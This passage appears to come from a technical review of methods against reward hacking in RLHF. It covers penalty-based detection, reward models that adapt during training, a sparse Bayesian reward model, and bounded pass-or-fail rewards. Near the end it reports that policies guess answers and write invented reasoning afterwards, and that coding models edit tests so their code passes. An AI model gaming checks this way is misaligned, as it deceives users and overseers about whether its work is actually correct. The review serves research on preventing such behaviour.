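The penalties reduced the later decline in benchmark scores and, unlike PAR, clearly raised the peak, though scores still fell somewhat after it. In counselling, the method found 20 patterns. The final policy's replies showed more than four of them on average without penalties, and fewer than two with penalties. The model that applied the penalties in training also did the counting, which biases the counts in Dynalize's favour, so the benchmark scores are better evidence. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the patterns they had found, but the policy still hacked it.

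*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model as the policy changes. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy produces while processing a response. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation. After each policy update, training adjusts only this module and the layer that outputs the score.

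The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent with a Qwen policy and 78.6 per cent with a Llama policy. Llama trained with GRPO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 29.5 per cent with a fixed reward model and 35.6 per cent with the new method. A version that updated only the output layer, without the hidden states, reached 32.0 per cent, so updating alone may account for about two-fifths of the gain.

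The method learns without new human judgements. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and treats the highest-scoring one as the better answer. If that response is a hack, the update can raise its score further. Huang and colleagues also add a loss term that widens the gaps between scores within a group, so that the policy keeps learning when the scores become similar. Reward shaping narrows the gaps between high scores, so the two could work against each other.

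**A sparse, non-negative reward model.** Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the reward model computes its score before policy training begins. Their model describes each response by a vector θ of non-negative features, and gives each feature a non-negative weight in a vector Φ that all responses share. The score is

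r = θᵀΦ.

Both vectors are random variables with priors that favour values near zero. This pushes the model to rely on a few features and ignore those that do not consistently help predict preferences. On a test set in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO on a larger version of this reward model, then compared it with the same Llama model before PPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 gave the trained policy 50 per cent wins, 28 per cent ties and 22 per cent losses. Two human experts judged 50 of the pairs, and their average rates were 51, 18 and 31 per cent. The 20-point lead in the human ratings has a standard error of roughly 10 to 12 points, so it only weakly confirms GPT-4.1's result. Because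 the opponent had no PPO training, this test also doesn't show how much better the new reward model is than an ordinary one.

None of these three groups appears to have combined its method with reward shaping. Fu and colleagues suggest combining PAR with changes to the reward model, but they tested such changes only with unshaped rewards. The combination makes sense because a repaired reward model can correct rankings, while a bounded reward limits the damage from the remaining errors. Duan and colleagues' scores have a lower limit of zero but no upper limit, so an upper bound could still be useful.

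If Dynalize were combined with a sigmoid, the effect of its penalty would depend on when it was subtracted. Subtracting the penalty of 0.5 before the sigmoid would reduce the shaped reward by 0.12 for a response at the reference score, but by only 0.011 for one scoring 4 points higher. Subtracting it afterwards would reduce both rewards by 0.5, which is as much as the shaped reward can rise from the reference to the ceiling. If the reward model changed during training, the developer would also have to rescore the reference responses after each update, because scores from different versions are not comparable.

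### Pass-or-fail rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This reward is already bounded. If the reference response failed, PAR gives a pass σ(1) = 0.731 and a failure 0.5. If the reference passed, PAR gives them 0.5 and 0.269. The difference is 0.231 either way, so PAR only shifts and shrinks the reward. In PPO, this has the same effect on the optimum as making the KL penalty 4.3 times as strong. In GRPO, it has no effect, as in the mathematics runs of Zhou and colleagues.

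Policies can still hack such rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues explain that a checker which looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A policy may then learn to guess from superficial patterns and write a plausible explanation afterwards. When a model writes code and can edit files, it may change the tests instead of fixing the program. They do not measure how often this happens. No function of the score can separate two responses that both receive a 1, so the check itself has to improve, for example by also examining the reasoning or preventing the model from editing the tests.

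Baldo and colleagues note that developers can optimise against pass-or-fail rewards for much longer than against learned reward models. A likely reason is that a program checking a numerical answer makes fewer mistakes than a reward model judging an essay. The bound alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the bounded step scores in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiments ruined a policy within one pass through the data.

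Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to future work. A useful test of PAR on those tasks would need rewards with more than two values, such as the share of unit tests a program passes.
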